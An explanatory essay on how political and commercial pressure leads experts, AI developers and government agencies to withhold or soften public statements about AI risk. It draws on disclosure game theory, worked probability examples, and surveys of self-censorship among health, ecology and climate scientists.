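# How political and commercial pressure distorts public communication about AI risk

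## What would it mean for pressure to distort what the public hears about AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of them. Possible harms range from biased hiring decisions and fraud to cyberattacks, new weapons and, in the view of some researchers, human extinction. Members of the public can observe few of these dangers themselves, so they depend on better-informed people, many of whom build AI systems, test them with a developer's permission or oversee them for a government. A risk statement is anything a developer, researcher or official says in public about how dangerous an AI system is or may become, including a claim that it is safe.

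Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders can lose customers, investors and government contracts, and their employees can lose a salary, shares in the company and future work in a small industry. Academics depend on grants and on colleagues who review their papers. Independent evaluators, who test a developer's models and report what they find, usually need that developer to give them access.

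Government officials answer to politicians. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported plans to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. No evidence links the planned cuts to a particular statement about risk, but they showed staff that their jobs were insecure. By November 2026, the government's small AI testing centre had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

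### Pressure, reprisal and distortion

Pressure is a penalty or reward, threatened, promised or merely expected, that depends on what a speaker says and not on whether it is true. A reprisal is a penalty that someone imposes on a speaker for a statement, such as a dismissal, a lawsuit, a government sanction, or the loss of a contract or grant. Pressure can silence people who have suffered no reprisal themselves. An employee who sees a colleague lose a job for criticising the company may decide to say nothing. This is self-censorship, which means withholding or softening a statement to avoid an expected reprisal, without an order to do so. When self-censorship spreads among people who have only seen others face reprisals, it is a chilling effect.

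Pressure distorts what the public hears about AI risk when it causes a gap between what a speaker believes or knows about a risk and what reaches the public. The result can be understatement, which makes the risk look smaller than the speaker believes it to be, or overstatement, which makes it look larger. A researcher who speaks frankly under threat distorts nothing, and neither does an executive whose sincere optimism happens to suit the shareholders. The definition fits less well when a company hires only optimists. Everyone there can say what they believe, and the public will still hear a lopsided selection of expert opinion.

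People in a dispute often mistake honest disagreement for distortion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposed opinions on AI risk, breaks speakers' arguments into chains of claims, some of which concern other people's motives. Six speakers blamed complacency and denial, including self-censorship, for delaying safety work. One attributed talk of human extinction to status anxiety. Accusations of distortion therefore come from more than one side, and settling any of them requires evidence of what the accused person believes.

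Honest error can look even more like distortion. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes how NASA scientists warned in February 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that signals coming ozone loss. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Critics in the conservative press accused the agency of stirring up panic for ideological reasons. The scientists had reported what their measurements suggested, so they had not overstated the risk in the sense defined above. But the attack put pressure on later statements. A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

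Legitimate secrecy is harder to separate from distortion, because the speaker does know more than the public hears. The difference is the reason for withholding the information. A rival can profit from a stolen training method, and an attacker from a description of a security flaw, only if the information is true, but an angry employer may fire a critic whether or not the criticism is true.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies urged a faster move to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. They withheld their methods after consulting the US government on what to disclose and when. Warning the public without revealing the means of attack is roughly what good practice would look like. Readers still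 have to trust the companies' assurance that the weaknesses are no immediate threat, because the details needed to check it were withheld.

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that withholding research may be reasonable when the harm from publishing it would be extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable, as with work that raises the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war.

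Some cases are harder to classify. In June 2026 the press reported that the US government had told its AI testing centre, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. An executive order had just called for a classified process to assess what such models can do in cyberattacks. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Budd's office (2026) accepted the security concern but asked them to let the centre publish where possible, noting that its published work had alerted businesses to vulnerabilities in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Five months later, ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing. Withholding evaluations is legitimate if they would show attackers what to do, but it is suppression if they contain conclusions that somebody in government finds unwelcome. A halt to all publication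 covers both kinds, and outsiders cannot tell how much of each there is.

### The forms distortion takes

Distortion seldom requires an outright lie. It can take at least six forms. Three have reported cases in AI, and the examples of the other three (delay, false reassurance and exaggeration) are hypothetical.

- Silence: NIST never published a finished report on the vulnerabilities that outside testers had found in AI systems. Several people familiar with the matter told the magazine Wired that the aim was to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.
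- Softened wording: the administration's AI action plan of July 2025 required NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework for managing AI risk, as The Decoder also reported.
- Delay: a developer completes a worrying test in March, launches the product in April and releases the result in June.
- Change of topic: insiders told Wired that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing research on job losses and preferred positive findings, such as the time its products save users, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.
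- False reassurance: an executive who privately expects serious accidents tells lawmakers that the company has the problem under control.
- Exaggeration: a company leader talks up a danger that he or she thinks remote, to make the product sound powerful or to win rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

Silence usually understates the risk, but it can also overstate it. A campaign group that leaves out a reassuring test result for fear of losing donors overstates the risk without saying anything false. Delay is particularly hard to judge from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI are not releasing the exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries, so the public cannot work out how long after the discoveries the warning came. They have a security reason for withholding the dates, but a company without one could give the same explanation.

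### Direct suppression and social punishment

Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship as action meant to keep particular ideas from an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. In what they call hard censorship, an authority such as a government, university or journal uses its power to stop an idea from spreading. Soft censorship relies on social punishment or the threat of it, such as ostracism, public shaming, damage to a reputation, or double standards in hiring, firing and funding.

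If Wired's sources are right, the unpublished NIST report is a case of hard censorship. An episode at OpenAI is closer to soft censorship. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had "laid into" Helen Toner, then a board member, over an AI safety paper she co-authored that implicitly criticised the company. Such a scolding does not withdraw a paper, but it can make the next author hesitate.

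Soft censorship can still be severe. Clark and colleagues point to research in which people said they would rather suffer various physical punishments than damage to their reputation. They also argue that kindness and concern for third parties motivate much of the censorship that scientists practise on one another. A mentor who advises a young researcher to drop a risky subject may only want to protect the researcher's career, but the public still loses the finding.

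Suppression of a report is easier to detect than social punishment, because it takes an order or at least a decision, and there are usually witnesses. One participant in the NIST exercise confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report had never come out. Social punishment is easy to pass off as ordinary criticism, and sometimes the critic believes that it is. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment on university ethics boards, which more often rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently, which nobody could have seen from a single rejection letter. The same difficulty makes weak work easier to defend, since a researcher whose paper deserved to fail may sincerely believe that someone censored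 it. Most of this evidence comes from universities and from disputes over race and sex, so it shows how the mechanism works but gives little indication of how common it is in AI.

### "Discourse impairment"

AI safety researchers have worried about this problem since at least June 2020, when Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. *ARCHES* lists "discourse impairment" among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely, alongside unsafe races between developers. The term refers to people and institutions failing to assess and address existential risk from AI because they have trouble communicating about it.

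They described four ways this could happen. People could learn to ignore warnings after too many false alarms. The subject could become tied to political parties. Researchers could treat information about the danger as too dangerous to share. Or the topic could sound like science fiction, and serious people would avoid it.

Critch and Krueger used climate science as a precedent for political division and its effect on experts. They cited Brysse and colleagues for the claim that climate scientists may systematically underreport their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. They said the same might happen with AI "someday", and offered no evidence that it had begun. Their idea covers more than distortion, because a conversation can go badly even when everyone in it is sincere, but their four causes don't include employers and investors, an omission that has come to matter a good deal. They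 recommended monitoring whether AI researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views to each other and to the public, and left it to social scientists to work out how.

### Detecting a gap when beliefs are hidden

Investigators can't observe a speaker's beliefs directly, but they can compare what the same person or organisation says under different conditions. There are three main ways to do this.

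One way to detect such distortion is to compare private statements with public ones, as researchers have done with Exxon's internal climate studies. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues in an interview that climate scientists' best guesses for many scenarios were worse than the figures in the official report. AI researchers have also given their views anonymously. Most of the interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw serious risks in handing AI research over to AI systems, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that such systems could improve themselves recursively.

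However, what people say in private does not always reflect what they believe, because they vent, speculate, try to please the listener and feel pressure from colleagues. When interviewees are anonymous, readers also cannot compare their answers with their public statements. The interviews show that concern is common among the people interviewed, but they cannot show that anyone is hiding it.

Another method is to compare statements that carry legal liability with promotional ones. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a securities filing, so a danger that appears in the filing but not in the marketing is worth investigating. But lawyers have reason to list every conceivable hazard, and filings deal with harm to investors rather than to the public.

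A company's omissions are no easier to interpret. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as an AI risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The companies that did not acknowledge misalignment may be understating the risk, or they may sincerely think it is remote. Saeri and colleagues caution that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without doing much about it. Their sample also leaves out several frontier developers that were not publicly listed.

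The last comparison is between what a speaker says before and after leaving a job or being threatened. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the New York Times in 2023 that he had quit Google so that he could speak freely about the risks; *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the article. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Such statements are good evidence that some insiders felt constrained or alarmed, but they are a poor measure of what the remaining staff believe, since the most worried people are the most likely to leave. Views also change over the years, and a departing employee gains new audiences and sometimes a new employer with its own interests.

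Threats are in principle a cleaner test, because the speaker stays in the same job, but timing can still mislead. Brysse and colleagues thought that fear of attack probably made some climate scientists more cautious, yet the pattern of low estimates was international and began before some of the best-known attacks. They attributed much of it to the ordinary scientific habit of restraint, which also makes scientists more cautious. A cautious statement about AI made after a threat may reflect both fear and restraint, and its timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

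## How can fear of punishment change what an honest expert says?

An expert who wants the public to know the truth can still have a reason to withhold it. *Political Correctness*, by the economist Morris (2001), shows this for an adviser who has no salary at stake and cares only that people make good decisions. She may hide a true finding so that people will keep listening to her.

Morris begins with the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Because racists also oppose affirmative action, if she tells the policymaker she advises what she concluded, he will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She is therefore tempted to recommend affirmative action even though she thinks it is a mistake. The policymaker can work this out, so he would not believe her even if she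 sincerely favoured it.

### How a true warning damages a reputation

In the formal model, applied to AI risk, a risk is either high or low, with equal probability. The adviser has evidence that points the right way more often than not, but she cannot prove what she has seen. An honest adviser wants exactly what the listener wants, while a biased one wants as much precaution as possible whatever the evidence. The listener does not know which she is, and her reputation is the probability he assigns to her being honest. She reports the risk as high or low, he decides how much precaution to take, and he then learns whether it was high or low. He updates her reputation, and a second round begins with a new risk.

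Morris solves the model backwards. In the last round, advisers no longer have a reason to protect their reputations, so an honest adviser reports what she found and a biased one always warns. The more the listener trusts the adviser, the more seriously he takes a warning, so both kinds of adviser want to enter that round with a good reputation. In the first round, a biased adviser must warn more often than an honest one. Otherwise, warnings would not hurt her reputation, and she would warn every time. A warning therefore lowers the adviser's reputation, even when it proves correct, and a reassurance raises it.

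A simple example shows how even a correct warning can damage an adviser's reputation, meaning the probability the listener assigns to her being honest. Suppose the listener thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased. An honest adviser reports her evidence, which is right three times in four, and a biased adviser always warns. If the adviser says the risk is low, the listener knows she is honest. If she warns and the risk turns out to be low, her reputation falls from 50% to 20%. If she warns and is right, it falls to about 43% (0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5)), because a biased adviser was certain to give that warning, while an honest one would have missed the danger a quarter of the time.

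An honest adviser with worrying evidence must weigh the harm of misleading the listener now against losing influence later. With the numbers above, Morris's formulas imply that she can always tell the truth unless the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. Beyond that point, she has reason to give some false reassurances.

Her caution then reinforces itself. The listener learns to expect false reassurances, so he gives reassurances less weight. He also gives warnings less weight, since a larger share of them now come from biased advisers. Once he is barely listening, a false statement does little harm to his decision, and the honest adviser loses her remaining reason to be candid. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the honest adviser's efforts to distinguish herself from the biased one leave the first round of advice with no information,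 so the listener cannot tell the two apart.

The model guarantees this collapse only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so it gives no reason to expect one in an emergency. Because the listener understands the adviser's incentives, his estimates are still correct on average, though less well informed than they could have been.

### Alarmists and mouthpieces

Experts who care about a danger may still understate it because they fear being taken for alarmists. For example, a researcher with an uncertain but worrying result about a minor AI product may leave it out of a talk, since alarmists would publicise it too. The researcher does this to keep some credibility for warning about a more dangerous system next year.

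When careful tests suggest that a model is safe, a researcher may fear looking like the company's mouthpiece for reporting it, because a paid apologist would say the same thing. The researcher may then add insincere doubts or leave out the result, and the public hears too much about danger.

Many people in AI could be suspected of bias in either direction. Morris finds that two equal and opposite biases can cancel out, leaving an honest adviser free to tell the truth, but only if the adviser has just two statements to choose from. With more options, statements cluster in the middle. One researcher who privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and another who puts it at 60% might both tell a journalist that the risk "deserves serious attention".

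Suspicion of incompetence can have the same effect. In an earlier working paper, Morris (1997) describes a good scientist who sees something surprising. Poor scientists see surprising things more often because they make more mistakes, so the good one may build a reputation on conservative findings before reporting a radical one. However, *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the "incorrect" position, also for the sake of their reputation.

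The first-round results do not depend on why the adviser wants to protect her reputation, which could be for influence, promotion or another contract. The effect of direct reprisal is even simpler to explain. If an employer dismisses anyone who gives a warning, an expert has a reason to stay silent whether or not the public suspects bias.

### Why listeners do not always read silence as bad news

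According to an argument economists call "unravelling", silence cannot hide much because listeners will assume the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

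By the same reasoning, if everyone knew that a developer had tested a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and the developer published nothing, the public should assume the result was terrible. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this attitude "extreme skepticism" and proves that it forces full disclosure in a similar sales model. He notes that the proof requires the buyer to be able to detect concealment, and so in effect to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

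In practice, listeners often don't know whether the speaker has anything to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. His answer, as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that a manager may have no evidence and be unable to prove it, so a manager who does have evidence can pretend to have none.

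In the apple example, suppose every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, but half the sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove that they haven't. Buyers can then no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by behaving differently, they value it at about 41 apples. Every seller who has counted fewer than 41 therefore stays silent, and one with ten apples is paid for 41. If only one seller in ten has not counted, the value of an unlabelled box falls to about 24. Sellers with few apples gain less from silence as buyers become surer that they have counted.

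A developer that publishes no result on cyberattacks may have found something alarming, or may never have run the test. The public can draw a firmer conclusion if it knows the test took place, even without seeing the result.

Fear of reprisal is another innocent reason for an expert to stay silent. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model a speaker who privately knows how much disclosure would cost, including the risk of lawsuits from employees, regulators or competitors. Dye's case is the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite. Listeners cannot tell whether a silent speaker has a bad finding or an ordinary one that would be costly to reveal. Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted the model to company earnings forecasts and found strong support for costs that vary and are hidden from outsiders. The companies disclosed a good deal of bad news, which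 older models with a fixed cost would rule out.

Unravelling also depends on speakers gaining by standing out from those with worse news. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that in many settings they don't. An employee whose manager dislikes any public comment on safety, favourable or not, may prefer to stay silent like most others.

### Weighing a warning: a worked example

Suppose a listener thinks a risk is equally likely to be high or low. An expert who is free to speak warns 90% of the time when the risk is high and, through honest mistakes, 20% of the time when it is low. In 100 high-risk cases and 100 low-risk ones, the expert gives 90 correct warnings and 20 mistaken ones, so after a warning the chance that the risk is high is 90 out of 110, or about 82%. The expert stays silent in 10 high-risk cases and 80 low-risk ones, so after silence the chance is 10 out of 90, or about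 11%.

Suppose an expert expects punishment for warning, and warns with probability 0.3 if the risk is high and 0.05 if it is low. The expert would then stay silent in 70 of 100 high-risk cases and 95 of 100 low-risk ones, so silence lowers the listener's estimated probability of high risk only from 50% to about 42%. A warning, which is rare, raises it to about 86%.

An expert who expects a reward for warning, such as publicity or a grant, might warn with probability 0.95 if the risk is high and 0.7 if it is low. A warning then raises the estimated probability that the risk is high to only about 58%. Silence lowers that estimate to about 14%, because the expert has turned down a reward by saying nothing.

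| The expert's situation | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Chance of high risk after a warning | Chance of high risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| Punished for warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
| Rewarded for warning | 0.95 | 0.7 | 58% | 14% |
| Punished or rewarded, with equal probability | 0.625 | 0.375 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Listeners should discount whichever statement the pressure favours. When experts are punished for warning, that statement is silence or reassurance. A listener who treats such an expert as free to speak will put the risk at 11% after silence, when 42% is correct. When experts are rewarded for warning, listeners should discount the warning instead, and one who ignores the reward will put the risk at 82% after a warning, when 58% is correct.

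Knowing which way the pressure pushes prevents these mistakes but doesn't restore the lost information. A warning from an expert who fears punishment for giving it is highly credible, but the expert gives one in only 30 of the 100 cases where the risk is high.

The last row of the table describes a listener who knows that the expert is under pressure but thinks punishment and reward for warning are equally likely. This listener's estimate stays near 50% whether the expert warns or stays silent. After a warning, a listener who is sure that warnings are punished puts the risk at 86%, while a listener who is sure that they are rewarded puts it at 58%. People who think AI researchers fear their employers and people who think those researchers want attention can disagree in this way without either side being dishonest.

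After a warning, the uncertain listener's probability that the expert was being rewarded also rises from 50% to 82.5%. If the risk then turns out to be high, that probability falls only to 76%. This is Morris's reputational penalty again, with different numbers.

### When a whole field is silent

If ten experts who expect punishment each decide independently to stay silent, the estimate in the example falls below 5%, so their silence should be reassuring despite the pressure. But if all ten saw the same colleague dismissed, their silences have a common cause, and a listener may learn little more from ten than from one. If the experts are ordered not to comment at all, the estimate stays at 50%, because they would be silent whatever they had found. The reported halt to publication at the US government's AI testing centre would likewise prevent outsiders from inferring anything about its findings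 from its silence.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, prompted lawsuits from people who feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) considers how a judge could assess that claim and observes that every potential expert witness had a personal stake, such as wanting a viable scientific career. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in experiments at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, and CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. A physicist with private doubts about the collider's safety therefore had good reason to stay silent.

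This reasoning about incentives does not show that any physicist had such doubts. Johnson also mentions the fear of falling into the black hole, which would have given a real doubter a powerful reason to speak. The collider has since run for years without the feared disaster, and the simplest explanation of the general silence is that most physicists thought it safe. Still, the incentives made that silence weaker evidence of safety than a judge in 2009 could otherwise have taken it to be.

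### How realistic are the assumptions?

The models assume that listeners allow for the speaker's incentives, but real listeners often don't allow for them enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. On average, the senders accurately predicted how receivers would act. If the public responds to AI developers' silence in the same way, pressure will mislead people as well as leave them less informed.

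Morris's result also depends on the adviser being unable to prove what she has seen. If she could prove it afterwards, concern for her reputation would encourage honesty. A researcher who can publish a test for others to repeat is in a much stronger position than one who has only a judgement about whether a future system might escape human control. Many of the largest questions about AI risk depend on judgements of this kind.

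The result in this example depends on whom the threat silences. The example assumes that fear removes a larger share of mistaken warnings than of correct ones, which makes the remaining warnings slightly more credible than those of an expert who faces no punishment. But careful people may be easier to frighten than reckless ones. If the punished expert gave mistaken warnings with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05, a warning would raise the estimate only to about 67%. Speaking under threat is evidence that the expert believes the warning, but the expert may still be mistaken.

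Suspicion of biased speakers also has benefits. Morris shows that it can lead a biased adviser to exaggerate less and that it helps the listener learn whom to trust. If the public stopped asking about motives, honest experts would face one less pressure, but lobbyists could exaggerate more freely.

The most doubtful assumption may be that people tell the truth only when it benefits them. Loury argues in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that even sincere people may not benefit from candour, especially when they address several audiences at once. But some people dislike lying for its own sake and will accept a loss to avoid it. Morris acknowledges that such an honest adviser is more likely to distinguish herself from a biased one, because she still has a reason to tell the truth when nobody believes her. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a post at Google to speak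 freely, and whistleblowers often describe their motives as moral.

If half of the experts under threat spoke as freely as they would without it, silence would lower the estimate to about 31% instead of 42%. But if those experts then resigned or lost their jobs, later silence from the organisation would be less reassuring, because the people most likely to speak up would have left.

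## How often do scientists soften or withhold findings under pressure?

When experts are afraid, the public's loss depends on how many of them soften or withhold their findings, and we cannot get that number from a model. Some of the best figures come from health research and ecology, where social scientists have asked researchers whether they changed or withheld their work, and who wanted them to.

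### Threats that nobody carried out

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Four of the grants funded studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October several Republicans asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and a congressional staff member then mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had compiled the list. The Republicans apologised, the NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and no researcher lost one.

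Two to three years later, Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the targeted researchers and sent a questionnaire to all 162, of whom 82 (51%) completed it. Of the respondents, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and summaries of their grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one wrote. Another 24% went further, with 7% reframing studies to make them less sensitive and 17% dropping studies or deciding not to renew them. Four researchers changed careers because of the controversy, including one who left the country and another who left academic research.

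More researchers changed their wording (51%) than abandoned studies (17%, or about 14 people), but the abandoned studies are probably more serious because nobody will read what they would have found. Most of the researchers thought the wording changes were cosmetic, and NIH staff often recommended them.

About a quarter of the respondents changed what they studied, even though the critics had lost the vote and the NIH's review had also gone against them. A threat can therefore change research even if nobody carries it out. The answers suggest that respondents were trying to protect their own funding. More than half thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes this difference to their expectation that self-censorship would protect them.

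About 10% said the attack had strengthened their commitment to finish and publicise their research. But even researchers who called it an honour to be on the list censored themselves.

Kempner cautions that the respondents were recalling events from years earlier and that the study cannot show that the controversy caused the changes they described. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were noticeably eager to participate, so the sample could be skewed either way. Studies of sex cannot be counted by searching grant records, because some researchers delete the words that would identify such studies. Everyone in the study had been named by the critics, so it is unknown how many unlisted colleagues saw the list and quietly chose another subject.

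### Pressure from funders and employers

Kempner's researchers mostly changed their plans, whereas *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) asked about results that already existed. The study contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise and sexual health or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. Researchers from 104 trials replied, and 98 of them answered the questions about seven kinds of interference by a funder, such as delaying a report until after an election or asking for different conclusions. Eighteen of the 98 (18%) reported at least one kind. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to see unfavourable results published, which could mean anything from expressing displeasure to blocking publication.

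No author with industry funding reported any interference. This is only weak evidence that companies interfere less than governments, because the sample was small and included only published trials, which excludes any trial a company had suppressed completely. Government agencies whose main business was not research had the highest rate of reported interference, at 28%, compared with 19% for dedicated research agencies, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

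In August 2006 Yazahmeidi and Holman questioned 302 public health academics at 17 Australian universities. Holman (2008) reports in *An end to suppressing public health information* that 64 of them (21%) said a government had suppressed their research, in 85 instances over five and a half years. Usually the government agency had toned down the results, delayed them or forbidden publication. It could do this because it had supplied the data or commissioned the work, with conditions attached. In 48% of cases the researchers believed they were targeted because their work drew attention to failings in health services. They said the agency succeeded 87% of the time, though they may have forgotten some attempts that failed.

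The two rates are similar, and both are close to the 24% of Canadian federal scientists who said someone had asked them to leave findings out of a report. But McCrabb and colleagues asked about a single trial, while the Australian academics were looking back over several years of work. If both groups had been asked the same question, the rate in the trials would presumably have been higher.

In *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*, Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues (2020) surveyed scientists employed by companies, whom neither of the other surveys included, along with government and university staff. They advertised an online questionnaire through the Ecological Society of Australia and received 220 complete replies. Among government respondents, 34% said their employer had altered their work to play down, hide or mislead about environmental damage,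 compared with 30% in industry and 5% in universities. Even more reported outright bans on speaking publicly about their research (52% in government, 38% in industry and 9% in universities).

Those figures concern what employers did. When Driscoll and colleagues asked about self-imposed restraint, the gap between universities and everyone else narrowed. Three-quarters of all respondents had at some time turned down a chance to contribute to public debate. Those in government mostly blamed senior managers (82%) and workplace policy (72%). University staff feared that journalists would misrepresent them (76%) or draw them beyond their expertise (73%), and 53% feared for their funding. Only some of this is distortion in the sense used here. An ecologist who won't discuss mining because the university takes money from a mining company is under pressure, unlike one who sensibly declines a question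 about economics.

Respondents held back far more often with the press (36%) and on social media (35%) than in conference talks (9%) or journal papers (7%). Scientists can therefore be fairly frank in the literature while telling the public much less. About a third of respondents had secretly passed information to colleagues who were freer to use it.

### From an institute's budget to one researcher's interview

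For *The trickle-down of political and economic control* (2022), Saikkonen and Väliverronen interviewed ten Finnish environmental scientists, chosen because they had experienced attempts to suppress their work. A sample this small, selected this way, cannot show how common such attempts are. The scientists' accounts do show how pressure on an organisation can reach someone whom no minister or company has contacted.

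Pressure on scientists can start with funding. In 2015 and 2016 the Finnish government cut more than €60 million from the budgets of its research institutes and moved it into competitive funds, most of it into one that politicians steered more closely. A professor who had studied forests at one institute recalled managers announcing staff reductions once or twice a year, at a time of political argument over forestry subsidies. Staff came to feel it was best for everyone to "stay in line".

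Managers then pass the worry on to their staff. Another interviewee and some colleagues drafted a letter to a newspaper with recommendations on a subject already under public discussion. Their manager stopped it, and they later learned that the letter was thought to endanger some of their funding.

In a third account, a researcher said that when colleagues at the institute said something unwelcome in the media, outsiders immediately phoned their managers. A senior ministry official also told a gathering of executives that the researcher's studies were "extremely harmful" to Finland's interests. The researcher's manager, who was in the room, rang afterwards to discuss what to do, and the researcher asked whether to start lying about the results.

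Findings can also be softened less visibly, in press releases. According to one interviewee, a company that dislikes a finding may ask the institute's management to reword the announcement, and a busy researcher may approve the softened version without noticing what was removed. To readers, it looks like any other press release. The same could happen at an AI company, where the researcher who ran a test often doesn't write the announcement.

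### Did climate scientists err on the side of caution?

These figures all depend on scientists admitting or complaining that something was held back. Brysse and colleagues instead looked for understatement in the published record. They collected earlier comparisons between real events and the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

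Several projections had been too low. The IPCC's 2001 report implied that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had simulated, and rain intensified faster than predicted in places that were already wet. No projection included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. But temperatures had risen roughly as the later reports projected, and the IPCC's statements on hurricanes were close to those of other experts. Its 1990 report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

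Brysse and colleagues call the overall tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and blame it mainly on the professional norms of restraint, objectivity, scepticism, dispassion and moderation. A scientist who follows these norms demands more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Statistical convention has a similar effect, because it guards more strictly against false alarms than against missing real ones. Brysse and colleagues found similar resistance among geologists in the 1980s to the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry was applying pressure on that question.

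Political attacks push in the same direction as the norms, so their effects are hard to separate. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told Brysse and colleagues that the vilification of Ben Santer, who led the chapter attributing warming to human activity in the 1995 report, had made later contributors more cautious. The treatment of Antarctic ice in the 2007 report is more ambiguous evidence of a chilling effect. The report left any future speeding-up of the ice flow out of its sea-level range, because the models could not handle it, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, some scientists published individual estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible at the time, and they may well have.

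Brysse and colleagues had used a comparison of projections by Roger Pielke Jr. of the University of Colorado, but he was unconvinced by their paper. In *Science is the Shortcut* (2013) he counted 11 comparisons in it, in which five projections were accurate, five were too low and one was too high. He pointed out that the IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, so a critic could choose a different handful and show exaggeration. Robert Watson, a former IPCC chair, had said that the mistakes found in that report all appeared to overstate the impact of climate change. Pielke (2013) says the journal that had published Brysse and colleagues asked him to leave its editorial board five days after his critique appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the critique was the reason, but other critics could easily have concluded that it was.

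In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) called the evidence "weak tea". He thought the Antarctic and ozone cases showed a preference for numbers over qualitative judgement and a need for better caveats. He also named colleagues who had made dramatic predictions, such as vanishing Arctic ice and even global cooling, and said that he and others had criticised the ice predictions for lacking a physical basis. A scientist signing as "stefan" replied beneath the article that such people were exceptions, and that anyone who takes a bold position risks ridicule, public attack and a loss of credibility.

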